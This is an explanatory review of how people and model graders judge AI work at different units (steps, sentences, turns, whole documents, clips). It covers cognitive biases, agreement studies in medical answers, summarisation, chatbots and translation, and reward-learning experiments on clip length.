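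In a 2022 meta-analysis of 58 samples, Balca Alaybek and colleagues found that the peak and end together correlated with retrospective ratings at about 0.58, while duration had almost no effect. However, the average of the moment-to-moment ratings predicted them about equally well. Peaks, ends and averages tend to rise and fall together, so a high correlation for the peak-end rule doesn't mean that people ignore the rest of the experience. In an experiment with a demanding mental task, *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much effort people remembered, while the total did not.

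*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the rule weakens after several weeks and works less well for ordinary experiences. When people in three national samples rated a whole day, the time-weighted average of their feelings predicted the rating best, and the end of the day hardly mattered.

These experiments asked people how they had felt, whereas a rater judges how well someone else worked and can usually return to the record. It is an open question whether the peak-end rule applies to such a rater. If it does, it could change which run gets the higher rating. Suppose the six segments of one run deserve scores of 8, 8, 3, 8, 2 and 8 out of ten, and every segment of another run deserves a 6. The first run has the higher average, at 6.2, but its worst and last segments average only 5, so a rater who follows the peak-end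 rule would prefer the second run.

That preference needn't be a mistake. If the segment with a score of 2 contains an email that can't be unsent, that segment should count for more than one sixth of the overall judgement. The last steps may also deserve extra weight because they produce the report the employee will use. Duration neglect is harder to defend when an agent spends forty steps on work that should take ten, since the user pays for all of them.

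Step labels reduce the demands on memory because the rater records each judgement while reading, but they may not change a later overall rating. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* notes that in Fredrickson and Kahneman's study, viewers gave similar overall ratings whether or not they had also rated the clips moment by moment. Labelling every step of an agent's trajectory involves more than moving a slider, so it could have a larger effect on the overall rating. A researcher could test for a memory effect by placing the same harmless detour at the start or end of a trajectory and comparing people who rate with and without access to the record. If only those without access give a lower score when the detour comes late, memory is the likely cause.

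### Judging a decision by its result

A rater with access to the record can still show *outcome bias*, the tendency to think better of a decision because it turned out well. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in five experiments in 1988. Students read about other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life if it succeeded, but 8% of patients died from it. Versions of the story differed only in whether the man survived.

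The students knew they had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, yet they rated the thinking behind a decision as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. In the gambles, they also rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, so knowing the principle was not enough to prevent the bias.

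Someone rating an agent can easily be in the same position. Suppose the agent can't tell which of two projects should pay for a hotel, and picks one without asking the employee. Its process was the same whether the guess was right or wrong, so the judgement of that process should be the same too. But raters may pass the guess if they see the employee accept the report, and fail it if they see the employee complain.

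But outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about a decision. Suppose a rater doesn't understand tax rules and thinks an agent's choice was equally likely to be sound or careless. If sound choices succeed 90% of the time and careless ones 60%, the rater should put the probability that the choice was sound at 60% after a success and 20% after a failure. Baron and Hershey ruled out this explanation for the students' ratings by giving them all the relevant information. An expert who has read everything the agent saw also learns much less from the result.

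*Hindsight bias* is a related error. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how events turned out think the result was easier to foresee than people who don't know. Someone who knows that the exchange rate at step 23 was wrong may think the agent should have noticed immediately, even if nothing on the screen pointed to a mistake before step 31.

### What later steps reveal about earlier ones

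Hiding the rest of the episode would protect a rater from both errors, but it would also hide what many steps were for. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using language models rather than people as judges. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where a typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet.

A model called JEV scored each of 2,849 actions in 167 trajectories for whether it had contributed usefully to the goal. Liu and colleagues first showed JEV the trajectory only up to the action, then added the action's immediate result, and then more and more of the later steps. They ranked the actions within each trajectory by score and measured how far each one moved from its original rank.

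Seeing the immediate result moved actions by an average of 1.95 positions in the ranking, and seeing the full trajectory moved them by 3.30. Trajectories averaged about 17 actions, and a random shuffle of that many would move each one by about 5.6 positions on average. Seeing the later steps therefore changed the order considerably. Generosity towards successful runs can't explain this, because raising every score equally would leave the ranks unchanged.

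In one trajectory, the agent put the mug in the cabinet before heating it, took it out again, heated it and put it back. The table gives some of JEV's scores, from 0 to 1.

| Action | Trajectory up to the action | With its immediate result | Full trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look around again, learning nothing new | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
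| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The score for opening the microwave rose sharply once the later steps were visible. The second look was clearly pointless even without hindsight, and its score hardly changed. Showing the immediate result made one judgement worse, because JEV scored putting the cold mug in the cabinet even higher when the result showed the mug there. Showing the whole trajectory didn't fully correct this mistake. JEV still scored putting away the cold mug, which the agent had to undo, higher than going to the microwave, which was necessary.

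The wording of the question determined whether the extra information helped. In 462 other comparisons, each using a full ALFWorld trajectory, Liu and colleagues asked JEV either whether an action had helped or how likely the task was to succeed after it. The question about helping also included the warning "Later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful." Actions that completed a subgoal scored 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing on the question about helping, but only 0.05 higher on the question about success. A judge who can see the ending can give almost the same answer to the success question at every step, so sixty such labels would contain little more information than one verdict on the episode.

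Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model on the same household tasks. When JEV was given full trajectories, the model succeeded on 82.9% of tasks if JEV judged whether each action helped, but on only 69.3% if it predicted success. When JEV was given only the steps up to each action, the two questions led to similar success rates, 78.3% and 79.0%. Judging whether each action helped, with the full trajectory available, therefore beat the next best combination by 3.9 points. That is only slightly more than the variation between evaluation runs, but the same combination also did best in a simulated online shop.

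None of this shows that human raters would change their rankings in the same way. People may infer more readily than JEV that an agent is opening a microwave to heat a mug, so they may need less hindsight. They may also be more prone to outcome bias. The episodes had at most 30 actions, and in longer ones the later steps could be harder to relate to the earlier ones.

The same later step can provide useful hindsight and cause outcome bias, so the question has to specify what the rater should judge. Raters need later steps to judge whether an action helped. To judge whether the action was reasonable when the agent took it, they should use later steps only to clarify what the agent already knew. If the person who received the draft at step 44 replies that they should not have access to it, the reply shows that the email breached privacy, but not that the agent was careless, unless the trajectory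 already contained the access rules.

A researcher could measure outcome bias in step labels by giving two groups the same trajectory up to the hotel guess and then different endings. In the first ending, the employee confirms the project the agent chose, and in the second, names the other project. The endings don't change what the agent knew when it guessed, so any difference between the groups in how reasonable they find the guess is bias. A third group, who rate the guess before seeing an ending, would show whether the good ending raises the rating, the bad ending lowers it, or both.

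## Experiments on AI-written text judged by sentence, turn and whole document

JEV scored an action differently when its input included what came later. Researchers can study a similar question in people by asking them to judge the same AI-written answer, summary, conversation or translation both in parts and as a whole. Unlike many of an agent's steps, sentences change nothing outside the text, but later sentences often depend on earlier ones.

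### Medical answers, whole and by sentence

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that patients had asked a health app and collected an answer to each from a physician, from GPT-4 and from Llama 3.1. Six freelance physicians then rated the 300 answers on whether they were correct, addressed the question and told the patient about risks.

Three physicians rated each answer in two ways. They gave the whole answer one rating per quality, and they rated up to six sentences that the researchers had picked at random, highlighted one at a time within the full answer. The physicians alternated between blocks of the two tasks. Because the same physicians rated the same answers both ways, differences between people or between answers are unlikely to explain the results. However, a physician who had already rated a whole answer may have remembered that rating when rating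 its sentences.

The table shows how much the physicians agreed with each other. It also lists the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for GPT-4, Llama and the physician's answer, in that order. Agreement on sentences has two values because the researchers compared the ratings both directly and after turning them into one verdict per answer.

| Quality | Agreement, whole answers | Agreement, sentences | Scores, whole answers | Scores, sentences |
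|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 | 0.92, 0.93, 0.78 | 0.98, 0.93, 0.99 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 | 0.91, 0.94, 0.70 | 0.79, 0.74, 0.64 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 | 0.20, 0.38, 0.03 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.29 |

Rating individual sentences raised agreement on correctness and lowered it on relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest this is because a physician can check a single claim against medical knowledge, but relevance depends on how the parts of an answer relate to each other and to the question. For example, one patient asked whether an acne drug was like an antibiotic and whether it could harm a baby. One sentence in the physician's answer said that the drug is for severe acne that other treatments haven't helped. That is true but answers neither question, so one rater might call it irrelevant and another might accept it as background.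 The study also defined a relevant answer as one that addresses all the patient's concerns, which few single sentences can do.

Risks are even harder to judge, because the rater has to notice missing warnings, which aren't in any sentence. Bologna and colleagues suggest giving raters a checklist of risks. Step labels can also miss omissions. If the agent preparing the expense report had overlooked a taxi receipt, all sixty steps could be correct and the report would still be incomplete.

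This account is plausible, but the agreement of about 0.9 on correctness is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The study used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing by chance would pick every category equally often. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it doesn't correct for the high agreement that arises when raters pass nearly everything. The sentence-based correctness scores average about 0.97. Two physicians who each failed a random 3% of items would agree 94% of the time, which gives a Randolph's kappa of about 0.9. The physicians may well have agreed on which sentences were wrong, but we can't tell from this figure.

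The scores for the physicians' own answers rose from 0.78 to 0.99 when raters judged sentences instead of whole answers. The higher score is probably closer to the truth, because these answers came from a reference set curated by a team of doctors. They were also shorter than the models' answers. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook elaboration for correctness, and that highlighting the sentence to be rated helped prevent this halo effect. The difference in correctness between GPT-4 and Llama was also significant in the sentence ratings but not in the whole-answer ratings. However, sentence raters can overlook errors that arise only between sentences, such as two incompatible doses.

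Physicians took 460 seconds per answer on average to rate six sentences and 239 to rate the whole answer, so two physicians could have rated the whole answer in about the same total time as one spent on sentences. They found the sentence task harder but less frustrating, and were about equally confident in both.

To reduce the rating work, the researchers recalculated the scores from only three of the six sentences. These correlated with the full scores at more than 0.8. Because the three sentences are part of the six, the correlation would be about 0.7 even if the scores of an answer's sentences were unrelated to each other. As with sampled segments of an episode, three sentences may be enough to compare models but not to show that a single answer is free of errors. The study didn't time physicians rating only three sentences, which might take more than half as long as rating six because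 they would still have to read the whole answer.

At the end, the physicians rated six answers a second time. Their verdicts on correctness matched their earlier ones 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences, whereas different physicians agreed with each other more on sentences. Six answers are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to assume that smaller units make each rater more consistent.

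### Summaries judged clause by clause

The study of medical answers followed up *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 162 papers and found only 44 in which people had judged long summaries. In 37 of those, the judges had rated each summary as a whole. *LONGEVAL* tested an alternative on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three annotators decided whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses.

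On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 for whole summaries to 6.8 for clauses on the stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 on the biomedical articles. Different annotators rated the whole summaries of the stories, so the drop there may not be due only to the change of unit. Annotators can also have similar average scores while objecting to different clauses. If a summary has 25 clauses and each annotator accepts each clause at random with 80% probability, their scores will have a standard deviation of only 8 points.

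A separate test gives better evidence that people can judge single clauses. The researchers altered 50 clauses in human-written summaries so that they contradicted the source, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators classified 93% correctly, with a kappa of 0.71, while accepting every clause would have scored 50%. Nobody judged whole summaries in this test, so it doesn't show how many of the same errors people would have caught that way.

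Judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in much the same order as judging all of them, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89. Kendall's τ compares how often two sets of scores put a pair of items in the same or the opposite order, and it is 1 when the orders are identical. Giving each annotator a different half helped, because three people then covered about seven eighths of the clauses. But judging only half increased the spread between annotators' scores by 30–40%. When annotators judged 30% or less of a biomedical summary, their scores differed more from one another than ratings of the whole summary did.

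Much of the work was getting to know the source. Annotators took a median of 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses and 41 seconds per clause overall. Highlighting the passages most likely to support a clause sped up the first few judgements but did not improve accuracy, and annotators said they still needed to read the whole source. Labelling an agent's steps probably also gets faster once the rater knows the task, which is another reason to expect limited time savings from labelling only some of them.

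Krishna and colleagues recommended judging faithfulness clause by clause, but warned that their result might not extend to coherence or to whether a summary includes the important information. *CQA-EVAL* later supported that warning by finding low agreement on the relevance of single sentences.

### Chatbots judged turn by turn

The natural small unit of a chatbot conversation is a turn, or one reply. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of judging conversations in which a person and a bot each spoke six times. Raters judged one bot or chose between two, either after every reply or for the whole conversation.

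The researchers compared BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, with three variants that they expected to be worse. One lacked training on dialogue, one could write shorter replies, and one had about a thirtieth of the parameters. The table shows how often raters preferred the main version. If that version was better, a higher figure means a more sensitive method.

| Compared with | Choosing between replies | Choosing between conversations | Rating one bot's replies | Rating one bot's conversation |
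|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Fewer parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |

No method was best in every comparison. Smith and colleagues think a reply that makes no sense in context is obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation, but that someone reading the finished record may miss it. A habit such as giving longer replies is easier to see across two whole conversations. Repetition and contradiction also appear only over several turns.

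The 93% figure overstates how well judging by turn worked. It is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won most of the turns, excluding the first turn, where the bots mostly exchanged greetings. BlenderBot won 82% of the remaining individual turns. The researchers chose this way of counting because it separated the bots best, so the advantage might be smaller with a new set of bots.

When raters judged each reply and then the whole conversation, their ratings of later replies predicted the final rating more strongly than their ratings of earlier ones. Raters may have remembered the last replies best, which would be a recency effect. The later replies may also have revealed more about the bot than the opening pleasantries did.

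Agreement between raters gives no strong reason to prefer single replies over whole conversations, or vice versa. *ComperDial* (2024) collected ratings of 10,395 replies and 1,485 conversations of seven turns each. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.56 for replies and 0.62 for conversations. These conversations were much shorter than most agent episodes, so people rating a whole conversation had little to remember.

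### Translation errors that no single sentence reveals

For years, evaluators of machine translation showed people single sentences in random order. This method was cheap and suited programs that translated each sentence on its own. In 2018, researchers using it reported that a Chinese–English system had matched professional translators on news articles.

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested the claim on the same translations. Professional translators chose between the human and machine versions of either isolated sentences or whole articles. When they judged how well the translations conveyed the meaning, they preferred the machine version for 50% of sentences but only 37% of articles. Excluding ties, they preferred the human version in 86 of 189 sentence comparisons and 104 of 178 article comparisons. When they judged only the quality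 of the English, they preferred the machine version for 32% of sentences and 22% of articles.

One article about a Chinese app showed why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees only one of these names can't tell that the article uses two others. Similarly, raters who see isolated steps would miss inconsistent conversion methods in an expense report.

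The experiment used few translators, and they agreed little, with kappas from 0.13 to 0.32. The machine had also translated each sentence separately, which made inconsistent names more likely. A system that translates the whole article at once might show a smaller difference between sentence-level and article-level judgments. Even so, parity on isolated sentences was not evidence of parity on articles.

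Evaluators can also show raters the whole text and still ask them to score small parts of it. The Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's largest yearly evaluation, took a step towards this in 2019. Raters scored an article's passages in order, one per screen, then the article as a whole, and couldn't go back or look ahead. In 2020, most raters of translations out of English saw the whole article on one screen while they scored its passages, and could change earlier scores.

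*On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared the two years. For the four languages included in both years, agreement on article scores rose from a kappa of 0.30 to 0.34, with scores within 15 points of each other counted as equal. The correlation between raters' article scores and the average of their own passage scores also rose, from 0.86 to 0.92. Grundkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the new screen made article ratings more reliable.

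Their explanation is that raters used the context. A set of 200 passages took 68% longer in 2020. Raters spent 66% more time on the first three passages of an article but only 20% more on the last three, which suggests they read ahead before scoring. Raters changed only 1.9% of passage scores afterwards, so most of the benefit probably came from knowing the article before judging its parts.

The evidence that reliability improved is mixed, though. Agreement on the averages of passage scores fell from 0.48 to 0.41. Agreement on article scores also fell, from 0.34 to 0.28, when measured with Krippendorff's alpha on the full range of scores. The articles and translation systems differed between the two years, which could explain changes in either direction. The closer match between article and passage scores could reflect better judgement, but raters may also have adjusted the final score to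 fit the scores they could see on the same screen.

### Marking errors before giving a score

Translation evaluators have since moved further from plain scores. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts read the whole document, mark each faulty stretch of text, and record the kind of error and its severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. The unit judged is therefore as small or as large as the error, and the rater doesn't have to judge every sentence separately. The conference's contest for automatic metrics has used MQM as its standard human measure since 2021. However, MQM needs experts and takes much longer than giving a score.

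Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested a faster method in which annotators mark errors as minor or major, without naming their kind, and then give each passage an overall score from 0 to 100. The marking is meant to draw their attention to the errors before they decide on the score. On English–German translations, annotators took a median of 34 seconds per passage with this method and 49 seconds with MQM. Each method's ranking of 13 sets of translations put 95% of pairs in the same order as an earlier, careful MQM ranking.

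For single passages, the overall score correlated better with the earlier expert scores than a score calculated from the same annotators' marks. The correlation was 0.23 in one group of annotators and 0.25 in another, compared with 0.17 and 0.24 for the calculated score. All four correlations are low, so neither score is a good guide to a single passage.

The overall score was also less sensitive to how thoroughly people marked errors. The second group marked an average of 1.00 errors per passage and the first marked 0.45, but the average overall scores were 84.5 and 81.8. For agents, this suggests asking raters to judge the whole episode even when they have already labelled faulty steps, because two raters may use quite different thresholds for flagging a step and still have a similar opinion of the run.

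The result was similar when the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators using the new method marked the damaged part only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM. Yet they scored the undamaged version higher 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM. Some evidently lowered the score without marking the reason, which doesn't harm a ranking but doesn't help a developer find the fault.

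Kocmi and colleagues also report higher agreement for the new method, but the comparison is uneven because the two MQM groups used different software and one marked about six times as many errors per passage as the other. When the same annotators repeated the task two months later, the new method scored higher on one measure of consistency (0.40 against 0.19) and MQM scored higher on another (0.21 against 0.15).

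People differ widely in how many errors they mark, which suggests that they overlook many. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review existing MQM error marks and delete, change or add to them. The marks came from the same translator, another translator or a language model. Even when translators reviewed their own marks, they deleted 10–11% and added new ones equal to 30–41% of the original number. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted 21–25% and added 55–59%.

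This second pass raised agreement between people who had not seen each other's marks. For English–German, agreement on how to rank pairs of translations rose from about 57% with a single pass to about 65% with review. The gain for Chinese–English was smaller, from about 53% to 57%. Review was compared only with a single pass, so the results don't show whether it is better than averaging two independent annotations, which would also take two people's time.

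Starting from a language model's marks improved agreement without extra human work, but existing marks can mislead reviewers. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document per language pair. Reviewers left 13% of them unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German, and one reviewer left 79% unchanged. Someone checking another person's step labels might likewise find the missed email at step 44 but accept a wrong flag on step 26. Planting a few false flags would show which reviewers need closer checking.

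### Splitting a scoring guide for model graders

If small factual judgements are easier for people, dividing a broad question might help model graders agree with them. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested this for separate criteria applied to a whole text. It used existing human ratings of school essays and of responses to detailed instructions, with both overall scores and scores for each criterion. For the responses, the criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description.

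The table shows agreement between people and GPT-4o, measured by Kendall's τ. The ranges cover the different essay criteria.

| Material | One overall score | Criteria scored in separate calls | Criteria scored in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | 0.44 | 0.36–0.50 | 0.39–0.46 |
| Essays about a story | 0.70 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Essays about an excerpt | 0.63 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.51–0.65 |
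| Responses to instructions | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Splitting the guide raised agreement on most criteria for the persuasive essays, whose overall guide combined many considerations, but usually lowered it elsewhere. Adding examples and background improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on the essay criteria, but not reliably on the responses. Splitting the guide didn't reliably improve Llama 3.1's agreement.

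These figures compare one criterion with an overall score, and the German essay study showed that single criteria can be less reliable than their sum. But when Huynh and colleagues combined GPT-4o's separate scores to predict people's overall rankings, agreement was lower than with its own overall scores for all four kinds of material. The way they combined the scores may partly explain this, since one essay counted as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion. The separate essay criteria also included spelling and grammar, which raters were supposed to ignore under the overall guide for the persuasive essays.

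The drop to 0.17 has a different cause. When GPT-4o received all the questions about a response in one call, it answered yes to nearly all of them. Asking the questions in separate calls brought its answers closer to the human pattern. A model that labels sixty steps in one call might show the same bias, although this experiment varied how many criteria each call covered, not how much work was judged.

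GPT-4o's agreement with the experts depended more on how well the experts agreed with each other than on the form of the guide. Its agreement with them was 0.79 on responses that all three experts had given the same overall score, 0.56 when two of the three agreed, and 0.22 when none did. An evaluator who sees low agreement between a model grader and people should therefore check how well the people agree with each other before rewriting the guide.

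*ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use tools during conversations, similarly found that agreement depended on the kind of question. People and a model judge agreed with a kappa of 0.68 on whether the agent had completed the task, but only 0.53 on five qualities of the dialogue, even with partial credit for near misses. The quality scores also ranked the agents quite differently from task completion, with a correlation of 0.23, so high scores were weak evidence that an agent had completed the task.

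## Reward-learning experiments on how long a clip people should judge

Developers who train an agent on people's judgements can compare units of judgement by how well the trained agent performs instead of by how much raters agree. Most of this research uses simulated robots and video games. People watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. A clip is a segment of fixed length, cut without regard to subgoals.

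These experiments need hundreds or thousands of choices, so researchers often replace people with a *simulated judge*, a program that chooses according to the task's true score. Confusion and fatigue don't affect its choices, so the results show how much a learning algorithm can learn from clips of a given length, but not how well a person could judge them.

### Training an agent from choices between clips

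In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method that most later work builds on. While the agent acts, the program picks pairs of clips of its behavior and shows them to a person, who chooses one, calls a tie or says they can't tell. A neural network called a reward model predicts a reward for every step, and the program adjusts the network until the clips people chose tend to have the higher total rewards. Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as it can.

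The reward model uses the comparative judgement formula from essay marking, but replaces the quality of an essay with the sum of a clip's step scores. A choice between two 25-step clips therefore gives information only about the two sums, and it takes many such choices to infer which steps deserve the credit.

Contractors made 700 choices for a typical robot task and 5,500 for a video game. Each choice took them 3 to 5 seconds, and the total time was between 30 minutes and 5 hours. On the robot tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. A human choice was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the simulated judge, except on one task where human choices were more useful. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips by making 900 choices themselves in less than an hour.

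### What a longer clip adds

The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps, and the game clips lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps. Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths to save the raters' time. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so making the clips shorter saved little. For longer clips, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range.

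With human raters, longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, though the paper gives no figures for this. A separate test on the robot tasks compared clips with single frames, using 700 choices by a simulated judge. The agents learned much less from single frames and would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the results from clips.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips and collected about a hundred times as many choices as earlier studies that used whole trajectories, in less than ten times the human time. Each choice therefore took less than a tenth as long. The earlier tasks were much simpler, so this comparison shows how much faster people judge clips, but not how much more an agent learns from them.

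Short clips can also be confusing, which may be why the agent trained on human choices in the game Q*bert never learned to pass the first level. In the driving game Enduro, training on human choices worked better than training on the true score. The score rewards overtaking, which an agent rarely manages by chance, but people also favoured clips where the agent was only getting closer to the next car.

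### Reward collected or distance from the best

The Enduro raters weren't simply adding up the points scored in a clip, as the formula assumes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare that assumption with another, in which people judge how far each action fell short of the best available one. They call this shortfall *regret*. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

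regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

where "best total" means the most reward that a perfect agent could still collect from that point.

Suppose submitting a correct expense report earns an agent 20 points, an ordinary step deducts 1 and a paid exchange-rate lookup deducts 3. The agent still needs one lookup, one step to enter the rate and six more ordinary steps, the last of which submits the report. The most it can score from here is 20 − 3 − 1 − 6 = 10. In clip A, the agent rereads two receipts it has already checked. In clip B, it looks up the rate and enters it.

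| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rereads two receipts | −2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| B: looks up and enters the rate | −4 | 10 | 14 | 0 |

Someone who judges by the reward collected prefers A because its penalty was smaller, but someone who judges by regret prefers B because both of its steps were necessary.

To find out which reading fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rules of a small delivery game, with rewards given as dollar amounts. After they removed people who had misunderstood the game, 50 people remained, who had made 1,812 choices between three-step clips. Regret predicted these choices slightly better than the reward collected did, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's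 actual choices a typical probability of roughly 56%, compared with 54% for the reward model and 50% for guessing.

A model with free weights for each part of the formula did slightly better still, with an error of 0.55. People gave almost full weight to where a clip ended but only about half the expected weight to where it began, so their choices fell between the two readings, though closer to regret.

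The two readings also differ when luck is involved. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high reward, but the full definition of regret still counts it as a bad decision because it is one on average. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on their training and the interface. Outcomes strongly influenced the students in Baron and Hershey's experiments, so raters who should ignore luck probably need explicit instructions to do so.

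Equal clip lengths create another problem for the reward-collected reading. If every step in the delivery game earned 1 dollar instead of costing 1 dollar, the totals of two three-step clips would rise by the same amount, so the predicted choices would stay the same. But the best strategy would change from finishing quickly to never finishing. The researchers had included some pairs in which the task ended partway through a clip, which helps to tell these two cases apart. When they left those pairs out of the human choices used for training, the agent trained under the reward-collected reading scored −12.7 and the one trained under the regret reading scored 0.999, on a scale where random actions score 0 and perfect ones 1.

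Knox and colleagues tested clip length only with simulated judges, using clips of 1 to 20 steps in randomly generated delivery games. Longer clips clearly helped when the judge went by the reward collected. Averaged over different numbers of comparisons, the rank correlation between clip length and success was 0.80 for an error-free judge and 0.51 for a noisy one. Length made little difference when the judge went by regret, probably because regret already accounts for where a short clip leads, while a judge who counts only the reward has to see the consequences within the clip.

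The test held the number of comparisons fixed, so a judge of 20-step clips saw twenty times as many steps as a judge of single steps. The result therefore agrees with what Christiano's team found per clip, but it can't show which length makes the best use of a rater's time.

### Dividing a fixed viewing budget

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) addresses that question by fixing the number of steps the judge sees. A total of N steps gives N/(2L) pairs of L-step clips. For example, 2,400 steps give 120 pairs of ten-step clips or 20 pairs of 60-step clips.

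Their model of the judge differs from both earlier readings. The judge adds up the reward in the clip and then estimates how much more the agent will collect if it carries on as it does now. Unlike regret, this doesn't require the judge to know the best possible course of action, but the estimate can be wrong by up to some amount ν. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per step. If each step earns between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the agent's estimated performance is at most

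(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The first term grows with L because longer clips mean fewer clips to average over. The second term shrinks with L because the judge sees more of what happens and has to guess less. The table gives values for γ = 0.9, ν = 3 and δ = 0.05, with a budget of 2,400 steps in all columns but the last, which uses 24,000.

| Clip length | Pairs | Error from having few clips | Error from misjudging the future | Total | Total with ten times the budget |
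|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.39 | 3.00 | 3.39 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 120 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 2.40 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 60 | 1.75 | 0.41 | 2.16 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 40 | 2.15 | 0.14 | 2.29 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 20 | 3.04 | 0.01 | 3.04 | 0.97 |

Of these lengths, 20 steps is best for the smaller budget and 30 for the larger one. More viewing time reduces the first kind of error but not the second, so it makes sense to use some of the extra time for longer clips.

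Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a simulated running robot with clips of 5 to 40 steps. The best clip length rose as the budget increased from one-sixteenth of the usual amount to double the usual amount. In three robot tasks with long episodes, at least one clip length they tried beat three methods that compared whole trajectories.

These experiments used a simulated judge instead of people, and it had two advantages over a human judge. Its estimate of future reward was the reward the agent later collected in that run. It also gave 50 separate answers for each pair, although the budget counted the pair's steps only once. The formula leaves out the time people need to understand each new clip. That start-up time makes very short clips slower to judge per step, so the best length for people is probably longer than the formula gives.

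The researchers also trained a language model to write less toxic text, with a program judging either single sentences or whole passages. As the passages got longer, toxicity fell sooner with training on sentences and later with training on whole passages. Toxicity suits sentence-level judging because a reader can usually recognise it in a single sentence. Relevance would be a harder test, since the physicians who rated medical answers agreed much less about it when they judged sentences.

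### Comparing clips from different stages

A choice between two clips is also less informative if the clips show different parts of the task. To open a window, a robot arm must reach the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows a clumsy pull and the other an efficient reach, it isn't clear what choosing the pull would mean.

Luan, Mu and colleagues (*STAIR*, 2025) showed people pairs of 20-step clips of a skilled robot opening a window and asked which was more useful for the task. People tended to choose the clip from later in the episode. If every action was close to the best available, both clips would have almost no regret, and a judge who went by regret would be nearly indifferent. In the delivery game, people gave half weight to a clip's starting point. Doing the same here could explain the preference, because a clip that starts closer to the goal would get credit for progress the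 robot had already made.

In the worst case, raters choose between clips entirely by stage, and only comparisons within a stage help the agent learn how to act. If clips come equally from six subgoals of the expense report, about one random pair in six shows the same subgoal. The other five pairs would mostly teach the reward model that submitting a report is better than opening receipts.

Luan and colleagues avoid such pairs without defining the stages in advance. Their program learns how hard it is for the agent to get from one situation to another, and favours pairs of clips whose situations are easy to get between. When people checked the pairs, they judged the two clips to be from the same stage more often than in pairs selected by PEBBLE, an earlier method.

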